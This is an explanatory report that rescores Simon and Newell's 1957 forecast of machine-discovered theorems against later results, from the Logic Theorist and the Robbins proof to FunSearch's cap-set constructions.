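# The 1957 forecast that computers would discover important theorems, rescored against AI mathematics since 2023

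## What was predicted in 1957, and on what grounds

In November 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the founders of research on artificial intelligence (AI), predicted that within ten years a computer would find and prove an important new theorem of mathematics. The ten years ended on 14 November 1967, and the prediction became a stock example of overconfidence. In 2020 the economics blog Conversable Economist still cited it as a sign that the people who know a field best may underestimate its difficulties. Since 2023, however, AI programs have been producing new mathematics, which raises the questions of when a computer first did what Simon and Newell described, and how much credit they deserve for predicting an event that came decades after their deadline.

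### The talk in Pittsburgh

Simon made the prediction at a banquet in Pittsburgh, during the twelfth national meeting of the Operations Research Society of America. Operations research uses mathematics to plan such things as factory schedules. The society's journal printed a version of the talk as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), which explains that Simon spoke but that the content was joint work.

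The talk contains four predictions. The one at issue is that "within ten years a digital computer will discover and prove an important new mathematical ..." The other three, also for the next ten years, were that a computer would become world chess champion unless the rules barred it, that a computer would write music in which critics found considerable aesthetic value, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of qualitative statements. Simon gave no probabilities for these predictions and no test for whether a theorem was "important".

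Beeson, in *The Mechanization of Mathematics*, dates the prediction to 1956. He says in a footnote that he believes Simon first made it then, in an inaugural address as president of the same society, but he cites no text of that address. This report counts the ten years from the printed talk because it has exact words and a date, 14 November 1957. Starting from the earlier address would move the deadline by a year or so, which hardly matters when the delay runs to decades. Beeson's wording matters more. He writes that Simon predicted computers would "prove new mathematical theorems", which leaves out both "important" and "discover".

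The talk annoyed at least one eminent reader, the mathematician Richard Bellman. In *Letter to the Editor*, Bellman (1958) advised forecasters to follow a "Principle of Optimism" and never make negative predictions. Simon and Newell (1958), in their own *Letter to the Editor*, took him to mean that their predictions were "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist", and answered each charge in turn.

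### Theorems, proofs and conjectures

A theorem is a mathematical statement that somebody has proved, such as that the sum of two even numbers is even. A proof is a sequence of statements, each of which is an axiom, an earlier theorem, or a logical consequence of the statements before it. *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* (Newell, Shaw and Simon, 1958) gives essentially this definition. The theorem about even numbers has a one-line proof, since any two even numbers have the form 2a and 2b, and 2a + 2b = 2(a + b), which is also even. In 1954 the logician Martin Davis programmed a computer in Princeton to decide statements about the addition of whole numbers. Davis (2001) recalls in *The Early History of Automated Deduction* that its great triumph was to prove this theorem.

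A conjecture is a precise statement that mathematicians believe or suspect but have not proved. An example from 1957 is the Robbins conjecture. A Boolean algebra is a system that obeys the same laws as "and", "or" and "not", and textbooks define it by a fairly long list of equations. Robbins conjectured that three short equations imply the whole list. Beeson notes that the logician Alfred Tarski studied the problem without settling it.

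A single counterexample refutes a general statement, however many cases agree with it. For example, n² + n + 41 is prime for every integer n from 0 to 39, but it is not always prime, because at n = 40 it equals 1681, which is 41 × 41. A construction, in mathematics, is an explicit object whose existence proves something. Displaying twenty points in a required arrangement, for instance, proves that twenty points can be arranged that way.

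### The Logic Theorist

The main evidence for the prediction was the Logic Theorist, a program that Newell and Simon wrote with J. C. Shaw, a programmer at the RAND Corporation. In *Allen Newell* (1997), a memoir of his colleague, Simon dates a hand-worked version to 15 December 1955 and a running program to the summer of 1956. In *Executable Archaeology* (2026), Shrager dates the first machine proofs to late 1956 and early 1957. By either account, the team had results before the talk, and *Empirical explorations of the logic theory machine* had appeared in February 1957.

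The program was given theorems to prove from *Principia Mathematica*, the three-volume work in which A. N. Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic. The book's early theorems belong to the propositional calculus, the logic of "or", "not" and "implies". Newell and colleagues compare the difficulty of these theorems to that of high-school geometry. In the main experiment, they loaded the axioms and then presented the first 52 theorems of chapter 2 in the book's order. The program proved 38 of them, storing each one it proved for use in later proofs. About half of the proofs took less than a minute, most of the others took one to five minutes, and a few took 15 to 45 minutes. The computer carried out roughly 15,000 operations a second.

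The program worked backwards. It started from the statement to prove and looked for something simpler that would be enough to establish it. Newell and colleagues show this on the goal "p implies p", with "(p or p) implies p" available as an axiom and "p implies (p or p)" as a theorem already in memory:

1. The program first looks for a stored statement of similar shape that would turn into the goal if it put new expressions in place of the variables. It finds none.
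2. Next it looks for a theorem of the form "A implies (p implies p)", because then a proof of A would finish the job. It finds one, but A turns out to be plain "p". Since p can be any sentence, true or false, nobody can prove it, and the attempt fails.
3. Then it tries to build a chain. It finds "p implies (p or p)", which has the right beginning. What remains is to get from "p or p" to "p", so the new goal is "(p or p) implies p".
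4. The new goal is an axiom. The search stops.

The finished proof, read forwards, combines two implications, p implies (p or p) and (p or p) implies p, to conclude that p implies p. It does not include the failed second step.

The program's success depended heavily on which theorems it already had in memory. It proved theorem 2.12 in about ten seconds when all earlier theorems were stored, but failed when it had only the axioms. When the experimenters added one theorem, 2.03, to the axioms, it found a three-step proof in fifteen minutes. Shrager has since rerun the program from code that RAND published in 1963. Under a fixed limit on effort, it proved 16 of 23 theorems in a few seconds on a laptop.

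The most famous result concerned theorem 2.85, that if "p or q" implies "p or r", then either p holds or q implies r. According to *Has Principia Mathematica been formally verified?* (Pratt, 2011), Whitehead and Russell needed six rather obscure steps and three earlier theorems to prove it, though the statement is easy to see by cases. If p is true, both halves are true, and if p is false, both reduce to "q implies r". The Logic Theorist found a shorter proof from the same axioms. Simon showed it to Russell, who, as Shrager recounts, was delighted. In a letter to Simon on 2 November, Russell (1956) had already written that he could well believe that a machine could do everything in deductive logic.

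The *Journal of Symbolic Logic* rejected a paper presenting the proof. Pratt came across two explanations, one that the journal would not publish a proof with a program as co-author, and the other that a new proof of such an elementary theorem was not worth the space. He could not trace the second explanation to its supposed source. Pratt suggests that there was a case for publishing the paper anyway, because this was the first time a program had improved on a published proof.

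The Logic Theorist had found a new proof of an existing theorem. Simon described the program carefully in the talk, crediting it with the ability to "discover proofs for mathematical theorems". His prediction, however, was that a computer would discover the theorem itself. The Logic Theorist's task had not included coming up with statements worth proving, since Whitehead and Russell had supplied them.

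### Heuristics and algorithms

Simon's predictions concluded an argument he made to operations research practitioners in Pittsburgh. He told them that their field had done well with well-structured problems, which people can state in numbers and solve by known methods, but that most managerial decisions are not of this kind. An executive drafting a sick-leave policy, for example, has to find the right words, and no known procedure will produce them. Simon claimed that computers could now start on such problems too, because he and Newell had "the elements of a theory of heuristic (as contrasted with algorithmic) problem solving".

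An algorithm here means a systematic procedure that is sure to reach an answer if it runs long enough, while a heuristic is a rule of thumb that shortens the search but may fail to find an answer. The Logic Theorist's test for similar shape is a heuristic that let the program attempt substitutions in only about a tenth of its stored theorems. Newell and colleagues compared it with an algorithm that generates every possible proof until it produces the right one. They estimated that this algorithm would need hundreds or even thousands of years for theorems that their program proved in minutes.

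That comparison made the Logic Theorist look better than it was, because much better algorithms existed. The simplest is the truth table, which lists every combination of true and false. Checking "p implies (p or q)" this way takes four cases, and the statement is true in all of them. Davis points out that the logician Emil Post had in effect shown in 1921 how to convert such a table into a proof in the style of *Principia*, and that Newell, Shaw and Simon seem not to have known this. In *Toward Mechanical Mathematics* (1960), the logician Hao Wang reported that a program he wrote in the summer of 1958 proved the same 52 theorems in under five minutes, of which less than half a minute was spent on the proofs themselves. Theorem 2.45 had taken the Logic Theorist 12 minutes and took Wang's program about 3 seconds. The two programs ran on different computers, so the difference in speed reflects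 hardware as well as method, but Wang's program was also guaranteed to end with a proof or a disproof for any statement of this logic.

Newell, Shaw and Simon wanted to model how a person searches for a proof, not to find proofs quickly. Davis thinks that Wang did not quite understand this, while Pratt says only that the two sides had different objectives. The aim of modelling human thinking also explains why a program for elementary logic could seem to bear on important new theorems. Simon held that finding a proof is "much like discovering anything else", a selective search among possibilities. If so, a program that can search selectively in one small domain already has the essential ability and only needs to be extended.

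The other evidence in the talk was weaker. Simon mentioned a program by O. G. Selfridge and G. P. Dinneen that learned to tell the letter O from A, a computer that designed small electric motors to customers' specifications, and another that played a fair game of checkers. He also mentioned the ILLIAC at the University of Illinois, which composed music using, he believed, the counterpoint of Palestrina. He warned that successful heuristic programs were "still very few". He based his predictions on these developments and on the speed of research in the field. He did not estimate how much harder an important theorem would be than theorem 2.85.

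### Formal proof, Lean, language models and agents

The Logic Theorist's proofs were formal proofs, written in a language so exact that a program can check every step. Mathematicians seldom write that way. An ordinary published proof leaves gaps for an expert reader to fill, and other experts decide whether to believe it. Lean is the formal language and proof checker that most of the recent AI systems for formal mathematics use. With its standard library of mathematics loaded, the theorem about even numbers fits on one line:

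`example (a b : ℤ) : 2 * a + 2 * b = 2 * (a + b) := by ring`

The text before `:=` states the theorem for any two whole numbers a and b. The words `by ring` are the proof, an instruction to show that the two sides are equal by the rules of algebra. If someone changes the last 2 to a 3, Lean rejects the line.

A language model is a neural network (a program whose behaviour comes from a huge set of adjustable numbers) trained to predict text. Given the words "the sum of two odd numbers is", a good one continues with "even". It can write a page of argument or a computer program in the same way. The big difference from 1957 is that a language model learns its methods from training, whereas Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote their search rules by hand. A model's arguments can look right but be wrong, so a checker such as Lean is useful.

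An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, memory and checks, alone or with others. In a simple case, the model writes a proof in Lean, the checker returns an error message, and the model uses the message to write a new version. The loop ends when Lean accepts the proof or the money runs out.

### Other forecasts of the time

Others besides Simon and Newell expected mathematics from machines, but most avoided naming a year. In *The new uses of the abstract*, a June 1958 *Fortune* article on applied mathematics, the magazine's science writer, Boehm (1958), thought it possible that "a computer someday will discover and prove a brand-new mathematical theorem." The phrase "discover and prove" is so close to the wording of Simon and Newell's talk, printed a few months before, that he may well have taken it from there. If he did, he left out the two risky parts, which were the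 theorem's importance and the deadline.

Wang made a bolder prediction about the mathematics, expecting "machine proofs of difficult new theorems", but was nearly as vague about when, placing them in the "not too remote future".

The forecasters who did give dates were mostly predicting machine intelligence in general, including mathematics. Muehlhauser (2016), who checked the original sources for many early AI forecasts, quotes several from I. J. Good, a British mathematician and cryptologist. In 1959 Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2" (1972 to 1989), if it came within a century, which he thought more likely than not. He expected that a machine able to design a better one would then set off an explosion, and that people would hand all the problems of science over to machines. In 1962 he predicted the explosion for 1978.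 By 1965 he was saying only that an "ultraintelligent machine" was more probable than not within the century. Simon said in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do, though Muehlhauser notes that in context Simon still expected people to keep an advantage in many jobs. Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, was less precise, writing in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved "within a generation".

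| Forecast | What machines would do | Horizon | Latest year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | Discover and prove an important new theorem | 10 years | 1967 |
| Boehm, 1958 | Discover and prove a brand-new theorem | "Someday" | None |
| Good, 1959 | Serve as a really useful artificial brain | About 13 to 30 years | 1989 |
| Wang, 1960 | Prove difficult new theorems | "Not too remote future" | None |
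| Simon, 1960 | Be capable of any work a man can do | 20 years | 1980 |
| Good, 1962 | Set off an explosive development in science | 16 years | 1978 |
| Good, 1965 | Far surpass every human intellectual activity | By the end of the century | 2000 |
| Minsky, 1967 | Reach the point where AI is substantially solved | "Within a generation" | Not fixed |

Only Simon and Newell tied a specifically mathematical result to a year. Wang, unlike the others, had an opinion about the order in which things would happen. He thought that machines would become useful to mathematicians sooner by formalizing and checking outlines of proofs than by proving new theorems, and that picking out interesting statements would be harder to mechanize. He had tried to do this with a second program, which formed and tested about 14,000 propositions in an hour and stored about 1,000 of them as theorems. He found the result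 disappointing because the program had discarded too few of the trivial ones.

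## Conditions for calling the forecast fulfilled, tried on results before 2023

Whether the 1957 forecast came true depends partly on what its words mean. Beeson and Colton knew about the same computer proof but disagreed about whether it fulfilled the forecast. Beeson decided that the forecast came true in 1996, while Colton decided that it had not in *Computational Discovery in Pure Mathematics*, his survey of the field as of 2002. Simon and Newell never explained how to judge such cases, so each part of their sentence needs a test that people can apply without guessing what the two men would have thought.

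### What the words require

The words "a digital computer will" don't specify how much people may help. Some help is unavoidable, since somebody has to write the program and give it a problem or some axioms. A usable test is whether the computer supplied the part of the argument that experts had been missing. People may also give the computer known theorems and adjust its general settings, but they may not supply the decisive steps.

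A hard case is the projective plane of order 10, a hypothetical arrangement of 111 points and 111 lines in which every line contains 11 points and any two points lie on exactly one line. Colton recounts that Clement Lam proved that no such arrangement exists, with the help of many mathematicians who wrote numerous programs during the 1980s. Nobody knew the answer beforehand or could have done the calculation by hand. But I would not credit the computer with the argument, because people had worked out which calculations would settle the question.

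To "prove" a theorem, the computer has to produce a complete argument, and expert readers or an independent proof checker have to confirm it. Agreement with many examples is not enough. The difficult cases are proofs that nobody can read. In 2016 Marijn Heule and colleagues used a general-purpose logic program to settle whether every whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no Pythagorean triple (whole numbers such as 3, 4 and 5 with a² + b² = c²) has a single colour. The program found that this is possible for the numbers up to 7824 and impossible for the numbers up to 7825. *Artifical Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty* (Dean and Naibo, 2024) puts the size of the proof at over 200 terabytes, too long for anyone to read. Heule and colleagues also verified it formally, so it counts as a proof despite its length.

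A theorem is "new" if mathematicians had no proof of it when the computer found one. The Logic Theorist's short proof of theorem 2.85 fails this test because Whitehead and Russell had already proved the theorem. A computer's theorem also stops counting as new if an older proof is later found in the literature. The test is harder to apply when the older proof has been lost, as happened with a theorem about the sequence 1, 11, 21, 1211, 111221. Each term describes the one before it, so 21 ("one 2, one 1") leads to 1211. The terms get longer by a factor that approaches about 1.3036, and the theorem says that the same factor appears from almost any starting number. John Conway and Richard Guy each proved this, but both proofs were lost. In 1997 Doron Zeilberger published a new proof, which relies on a program that ran through all the cases. The theorem counts as new for now, but would not if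 Conway's manuscript turned up.

"Important" is the vaguest word in the forecast. Colton requires only that a result be interesting in its context, for instance because it simplifies a proof or connects areas that seemed unrelated. Many published theorems meet that standard. Dean and Naibo have a much stricter category of "high profile" questions, such as those on David Hilbert's list of 1900 or among the Millennium Problems, though a theorem can be important without appearing on a famous list. In August 2024 they knew of no high-profile question that a computer could reasonably be credited with resolving.

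A standard between these two already exists. In the mid-1980s the Fredkin Foundation asked the American Mathematical Society (AMS) to administer its prizes for automatic theorem proving. According to the AMS's *Automatic Theorem Proving Prizes*, the Leibniz Prize was for a "substantial" theorem in which the computer played a major role. The paper had to be a natural candidate for one of the better mathematical journals, and good enough to compete for a prize. This works as a test of importance if we also require that the theorem deserve such treatment whoever proved it. Otherwise a dull theorem could qualify merely because a computer found the proof.

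The program SATO is a hard case. It settled more than 100 open questions about quasigroups, which are multiplication tables in which each element appears exactly once in every row and column. Together these answers may be quite valuable to specialists, but Simon and Newell predicted "an important new mathematical theorem", and a hundred minor theorems do not meet that condition. Judging too early is also a risk because, as Colton points out, a result may turn out to have applications that nobody saw at first.

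"Within ten years" sets the deadline of 14 November 1967, but a discovery can have several dates. The best one to use is the date on which the proof first became public in a form that others could check. For example, the theorem prover SAM helped solve an open problem in or before September 1966. *CRT-Aided Semi-Automated Mathematics* (Bennett, Easton and colleagues, 1967) reported the proof in January 1967, and the journal article, *Semi-automated mathematics* (Guad, Oglesby and colleagues, 1969), appeared in January 1969. By this test SAM's result met the deadline with ten months to spare, but if journal publication were the test, it would be more than a year late. A result that misses the deadline can still fulfil the rest of the forecast.

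### Two readings of "discover"

"Discover" is the hardest word in the forecast to interpret. On the proof-only reading, a machine fulfils the forecast if it proves or disproves an important open statement that people had posed. On the statement-and-proof reading, the machine has to find both the important statement and its proof.

The grammar favours the reading in which the computer must find both the statement and its proof. "Discover" and "prove" both take the theorem as their object, so "and prove" would add nothing if discovering a theorem just meant finding its proof. Ordinary usage also supports this reading. People say that Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem, not that he discovered it, because Fermat had stated it in the seventeenth century.

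The rest of the talk favours the proof-only reading. Simon used "discover" there for the Logic Theorist's search for proofs of given statements. He contrasted this with merely verifying proofs, and compared it to the work of "a scientist seeking the proof of a theorem". It is more natural to expect a better program to work on harder statements of the same kind than to start choosing its own. Besides, a conjecture becomes a theorem only when somebody proves it, so a machine that proves a conjecture gives mathematicians a new theorem. The statement-and-proof reading would also exclude Wiles's proof, one of the most celebrated of the twentieth century.

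Neither side of this argument is decisive, so it is best to score each result on both readings. That still leaves cases in which people ask a question and the machine supplies a statement as the answer. A group is a system with a multiplication in which every element x has an inverse x′, and mathematicians usually define groups by several axioms. Researchers at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois wanted to know whether a single equation would do. They generated candidate equations exhaustively and had the theorem prover Otter look for proofs that a candidate was equivalent to the usual axioms. One that succeeded was:

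x(y(((zz′)(uy)′)x))′ = u

This equation is easy to verify in every group. The product zz′ cancels, (uy)′ equals y′u′, and y then cancels with y′, which leaves x(u′x)′ = xx′u = u. Otter proved the hard part, that all the usual axioms follow from this one equation.

Colton counts such equations as both discovered and proved by computer. That is reasonable, but people had decided that a single axiom was worth looking for. If every answer to a human question counted as the machine's own statement, the statement-and-proof reading would be nearly the same as the proof-only reading. To keep them distinct, the statement-and-proof reading also requires the machine to come up with the question, so the group axiom counts only on the proof-only reading.

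### SAM's lemma, 1966

SAM V was the fifth "semi-automated mathematics" (SAM) program that researchers at the Applied Logic Corporation in Princeton developed for the US military. It derived consequences from a set of axioms while a mathematician watched the growing list of formulas on a screen. The mathematician could stop the program, remove distracting formulas and add new ones.

The open problem concerned modular lattices. One example consists of a point O in a plane, all the lines through O, and the plane itself. Any two of these objects have a "meet", which is what they have in common, and a "join", which is the smallest object in the collection that contains both. The meet of two different lines is O and their join is the whole plane, which makes each line a complement of the other. Each line therefore has infinitely many complements. In other lattices an element may have only one,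 or none. In 1965 Robert Bumcrot considered two elements that have exactly one complement each, and whose join and meet also have complements. He asked whether the join and the meet can also have only one complement each.

According to Bennett and colleagues, a mathematician was guiding SAM through the elementary theory, partly to see whether it could reach proofs of results that Bumcrot had already published. The hope was to attack the open problem later, but long before that stage the mathematician noticed that SAM had proved a formula that settled it. The formula, which Bennett and colleagues named SAM's lemma, expresses any complement of the join of a and b as the meet of a complement x of a and a complement y of b. If a and b have only one complement each, there is only one choice for x and y, so the join can have only one complement. The same argument works for the meet, with meet and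 join exchanged.

The result passes most of the tests. It was new, people checked the proof, and it became public before the deadline. The mathematician had guided the work but had failed to see the key steps despite "a reasonable amount of prior effort", so the computer supplied what was missing. SAM even partly meets the statement-and-proof reading, because nobody had asked it for the lemma. However, the lemma answered a question that Bumcrot had already asked, and a person had to see the connection. Bennett and colleagues named the resulting theorem after "Oglesby, SAM V", dividing the credit between Francis Oglesby, a member of the project, and the program.

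The result does not meet the importance condition. Bumcrot's article was two pages long, and the problem had been open for about a year. Argonne National Laboratory (1986) included the lemma in a collection of problems for theorem provers. Beeson cites the view that SAM's result was the first new mathematical result found with help from an automated theorem prover. If Simon and Newell had predicted only a new theorem and allowed for a human partner, they could have claimed to be right months before their deadline.

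### The four colour theorem, 1976

The four colour theorem is important beyond reasonable doubt. It states that four colours are enough to colour any map on a plane so that neighbouring countries differ. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, and mathematicians accepted it for 11 years until Percy Heawood found a flaw. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the theorem in 1976, using about 1,200 hours of computer time.

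Appel and Haken had reduced the problem to a finite list of map configurations, 1,476 by Beeson's count, and the computer checked them one by one. The journal's editors asked for an independent program to confirm the result. Some mathematicians at the time doubted whether this was an acceptable proof, but those doubts have faded, and researchers have since verified the theorem formally.

Beeson does not think this fulfilled the forecast, because the computer only carried out calculations that people had planned. Dean and Naibo likewise describe its role as confirming a lemma within a human proof strategy. They are right, because although the computer was indispensable, the ideas that experts had lacked since 1879 came from Appel and Haken. The theorem therefore fails the test for "digital computer" and the test for "discover" on both readings.

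### The Robbins conjecture, 1996

The Robbins conjecture is the strongest of the three candidates. In 1933 E. V. Huntington showed that three equations are enough to define a Boolean algebra. Herbert Robbins then conjectured that a simpler equation could replace the third of Huntington's. He kept the first two, which say that neither the order nor the grouping of the terms in a sum matters: x + y equals y + x, and (x + y) + z equals x + (y + z). His third equation was:

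n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x

In the standard example, + means "or" and n means "not". So n(x + y) is true when x and y are both false, and n(x + n(y)) is true when x is false and y is true. Together they cover exactly the cases where x is false, so joining them with + and negating the result gives x. This makes it easy to see that every Boolean algebra satisfies the equations. Neither Robbins nor Huntington nor Tarski could prove the converse, that any system satisfying the equations is a Boolean algebra.

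McCune (1996) recounts in *Robbins Algebras Are Boolean* that Steve Winker took up the problem in 1979 and looked for extra conditions that would make the conjecture true. Winker proved by hand, with insights from theorem-prover searches, that it is enough for the system to contain two elements C and D with C + D = C, or even just with n(C + D) = n(C). The remaining step was to show that the Robbins equations guarantee such a pair.

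McCune, who worked at Argonne, wrote the program EQP to reason about equations. He gave it the Robbins equation and the assumption that no pair satisfies n(C + D) = n(C). The other two equations were built into the program. EQP searched for a contradiction and found one on 10 October 1996, after running for about eight days and using some 30 megabytes of memory. The proof was fifteen lines long. According to Beeson, nobody noticed until a day later. Dean and Naibo report that the run generated 49,548 equations from more than 2.6 million attempts at rewriting.

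In 1997 McCune published a later, 13-line version of the proof. It gives an explicit pair with C + D = C, where C is x + x and D is n(n(x + x + x) + x). In the standard example D means "not (not x, or x)", which is always false, so adding it to C changes nothing. The hard part was proving this from the Robbins equations alone. McCune also used the original proof to guide Otter to a more detailed proof, which a simple checking program then confirmed.

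The result clearly passes the tests for "digital computer", "prove" and "new", although there are reasons to question whether the computer did enough of the work. Dean and Naibo point out that EQP worked on a reformulated problem, that the reformulation depended on Winker's lemma, and that the successful run followed several weeks of failed runs with different settings. They also regard the method as brute force. If the conjecture had been false, EQP could not have discovered this, since it would only have failed to find a proof. But the settings were general and contained no hints about Boolean algebras, and theorem provers had also proved Winker's lemma for themselves by 1996. Most importantly, EQP found the step that people had failed to find for about sixty years. According to Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Robbins equation*, every known proof still derived from EQP's as late as 2000.

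It is less clear that the Robbins theorem was important. The *New York Times* put the story on its front page and called the proof "major". A December 1996 mailing-list post, *breakthrough in AI*, argued that this was not a toy problem, because many able mathematicians had worked on it, but placed it on the fringe between mathematics proper and logic. McCune's paper appeared in the *Journal of Automated Reasoning*, a specialist journal on theorem provers, and it is hard to know whether a leading mathematics journal would have accepted the same fifteen-line proof from a human author. The proof is therefore a borderline success, 29 years late, on the proof-only reading, but it fails on the statement-and-proof reading because Robbins, not the computer, made the conjecture.

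### Why Beeson and Colton disagree

Beeson writes that Simon's prediction came true on 10 December 1996, the date of the *New York Times* story. His version of the prediction omits the words "discover" and "important", so EQP's proof easily meets it. He explicitly leaves programs that make conjectures out of his survey, so he doesn't consider the statement-and-proof reading.

Colton kept "discover" and "important" but dropped "new", which made no difference to the verdict. He accepted that EQP had proved the Robbins conjecture, and he called it an important theorem, but he objected that EQP had not discovered it. Sullivan (1997) had made the same distinction a year after the proof in a mailing list post, *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, where he called Robbins the closest match to the forecast he could think of.

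Colton also knew of programs that came up with statements for people to prove. NumbersWithNames, which he helped to write, looks for relations between well-known sequences of numbers. It conjectured that a perfect number, which equals the sum of its smaller divisors, always has a prime number of 1s in binary. The first three perfect numbers, 6, 28 and 496, are 110, 11100 and 111110000. Colton and his colleagues proved the conjecture. Graffiti, a program that makes conjectures about networks, has led to more than 60 papers by mathematicians. HR invents concepts, makes conjectures about them and passes the conjectures to Otter for proof. One theorem found this way is that in one family of quasigroups, a times b never equals b times a when a and b differ.

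| Result | Source of the statement | Source of the proof | Important, in Colton's view? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robbins conjecture | Robbins | EQP | Yes |
| Graffiti's theorems about networks | Graffiti | Mathematicians | Yes |
| Single axioms for groups | Exhaustive search by computer | Otter | Perhaps one day |
| HR's theorems about quasigroups | HR | Otter | Perhaps one day |

No row of the table has a computer in both of the middle columns and a "yes" in the last. That was Colton's reason for his verdict. He would have accepted the Robbins conjecture if the forecast had left out "discover", or the group axioms if it had left out "important". Beeson did not think that computers had become great mathematicians. He estimated that they had been the first to prove fewer than 100 theorems, and he did not expect a machine to answer a famous open question with a five-hundred-page proof soon. The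 two men would probably have agreed about what each program had done.

Neither of them required a particular method, although Simon complained to Colton that theorem provers had largely abandoned heuristics. The wording of the 1957 forecast does not rule out brute force.

### Checklist

1. "Digital computer": the computer supplied the part of the argument that experts had been missing. People may have posed the problem, written or trained the program, provided known theorems and adjusted general settings.
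2. "Discover": on the proof-only reading, people may have posed the statement. On the statement-and-proof reading, the computer came up with the statement and with the question that it answers.
3. "Prove": there is a complete proof or disproof, and experts or an independent checker have confirmed it. Its length and the method of search do not matter.
4. "Important": the theorem would merit a place in a leading mathematics journal, and consideration for a prize, whoever had proved it. Many minor theorems do not add up to an important one.
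5. "New": mathematicians had no proof when the computer found one, and nobody has since turned up an older proof.
6. "Within ten years": the result dates from the day on which others could first check the proof. If that day is later than 14 November 1967, the difference is the lag.

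## Searching for programs: FunSearch's cap sets and AlphaEvolve

SAM and EQP searched for proofs by deriving one formula from another. FunSearch, which Google DeepMind presented in December 2023, searches instead for computer programs that produce constructions. Its best-known results, on cap sets, are the first from a language model to be tested against the checklist in this report.

### Cap sets

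A cap set, or cap, is a set of points with no three on a line, in a grid where every coordinate is 0, 1 or 2. Three different points lie on a line if their values in each coordinate are either all the same or all different. Equivalently, their values in each coordinate add up to zero in arithmetic modulo 3, where 1 + 2 = 0. Some of these lines look like lines on paper, such as (0,0), (1,1) and (2,2), while others wrap round the edge of the grid, such as (0,1), (1,2) and (2,0).

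The four-dimensional version of the problem appears in the card game Set. As Scientific American explained in its report on FunSearch, the cards differ in shape, colour, shading and number of symbols. Each feature has three possible values, so every card is a point of the grid, and players look for three cards that form a line. The largest cap in four dimensions has 20 points, so at most 20 cards can lie on the table without containing a line.

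In two dimensions the grid has nine points and the largest cap has four, for example (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). These points use only the values 0 and 1, so no three of them can all differ in a coordinate. Three that broke the rule would therefore have to agree in both coordinates, which would make them the same point.

A cap in this grid cannot have five points. Each row can hold at most two points of a cap, so the three rows would have to hold two, two and one. Four lines pass through the point that is alone in its row, and together they cover the whole grid. One of them is the row itself, which contains none of the other four points. Those four must therefore lie on the other three lines, so at least two of them share a line. That line also passes through the lone point, so it contains three points of the cap, which is not allowed.

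*Large caps in F₃⁹ and F₃¹¹* (Holden, 2026) lists the maximum sizes of cap sets in dimensions 1 to 6 as 2, 4, 9, 20, 45 and 112. Nobody knows the maximum in dimension 7 or above.

### Capacity

Mathematicians are more interested in how fast the maximum grows with the dimension. If A is a cap with a points in n dimensions, then the points in 2n dimensions whose first and second halves both belong to A form a cap with a² points. If three of these points add up to zero, so do their first halves and their second halves. Since A is a cap, the three first halves must be equal, and so must the three second halves, which means the three points are identical. Repeating the construction gives a³ points in 3n dimensions, and so on, so the size grows by a factor of a^(1/n) per dimension. The four-point cap gives 4^(1/2) = 2, and the 112-point cap gives 112^(1/6), or about 2.195.

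The capacity is the smallest number that none of these growth rates exceeds, so every cap gives a lower bound on it. *Beating Product Constructions for Linear Equations Over Finite Fields* (Hametner and Tyrrell, 2026) proves that no single cap has a rate equal to the capacity, because any cap can be used to build another, in more dimensions, with a higher rate.

The capacity can't be more than 3, since the grid has 3ⁿ points. In 2017 Jordan Ellenberg and Dion Gijswijt proved that it is at most about 2.7551, which is still the best upper bound. Lower bounds have improved through better ways of combining small caps. Dean and Naibo recount that Yves Edel proved a lower bound of 2.2173 in 2004 and that Fred Tyrrell raised it to 2.2180 with a SAT solver, a general-purpose logic program.

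### How FunSearch works

People have to write two pieces of code before FunSearch can start, as Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) explain in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. One is an evaluator, which scores each candidate, for example by the number of points in a cap set. The other is a skeleton, a complete program except for one function that the language model will rewrite.

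The skeleton for cap sets is a greedy algorithm, which takes the option that looks best at each step and never undoes a choice. The missing function, `priority`, gives every point in the grid a number. The skeleton starts with an empty set and goes through the points from the highest number to the lowest. It adds each point unless doing so would complete a line, so the result is a cap set whatever the function is.

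The search began with a trivial function that gives every point the same number. If the skeleton breaks ties by taking the point that comes first in counting order, it picks exactly the points that contain no 2. That makes four points in two dimensions, which is the best possible, but only 256 in eight. A function that gave 1 to each point of the largest cap and 0 to every other point would make the skeleton return that cap, so the only difficulty is finding a good function.

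FunSearch looks for one by repeating these steps:

1. It picks two functions from a stored population, favouring those that are short and have high scores.
2. It puts them into a prompt, labelled as version 0 and version 1 in order of score, followed by the first line of an empty version 2.
3. The language model writes version 2.
4. The evaluator runs the skeleton with the new function and scores the result. FunSearch discards functions that crash or take too long.
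5. The remaining functions join the population.

FunSearch divides the population into "islands" so that the search doesn't settle too early on one kind of function. Every four hours it clears the half of the islands with the lowest top scores and restarts each with the best function from a surviving island. The language model was Codey, a version of Google's PaLM 2 with extra training on code. The team chose a fast model over a better one because each result took about a million samples.

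The output is the winning program, which is usually short enough for a person to read. A list of the points would be much harder to understand.

### What FunSearch found

In dimension 8, FunSearch found a cap of 512 points, beating the previous record of 496. Only 4 of 140 runs reached 512. The team simplified the program to extract an explicit description of the cap, which resembles the 112-point cap in dimension 6.

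This did not improve the capacity bound, because 512^(1/8) is about 2.181, less than the 112-point cap already gave. The team improved the bound with a separate search for admissible sets, which specify how to combine small caps into large ones. An admissible set consists of strings of 0s, 1s and 2s. All the strings have the same number of non-zero entries, but no two have them in exactly the same positions. Any three strings must also have a position where their entries are 0, 1 and 2 in some order, or where exactly two of them are 0. For example, 110, 201 and 011 form an admissible set, because their first entries are 1, 2 and 0.

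FunSearch found a full admissible set of 792 strings of length 12, the largest possible for strings with seven non-zero entries. This raised the bound from 2.2180 to 2.2184. When the researchers read the program that built the set, they saw that it treated the 12 positions as four groups of three, and that rotating the entries within a group left the set unchanged. Nobody had asked for this symmetry, and fewer than 1% of the full sets of this kind have it, but every full set that FunSearch found did.

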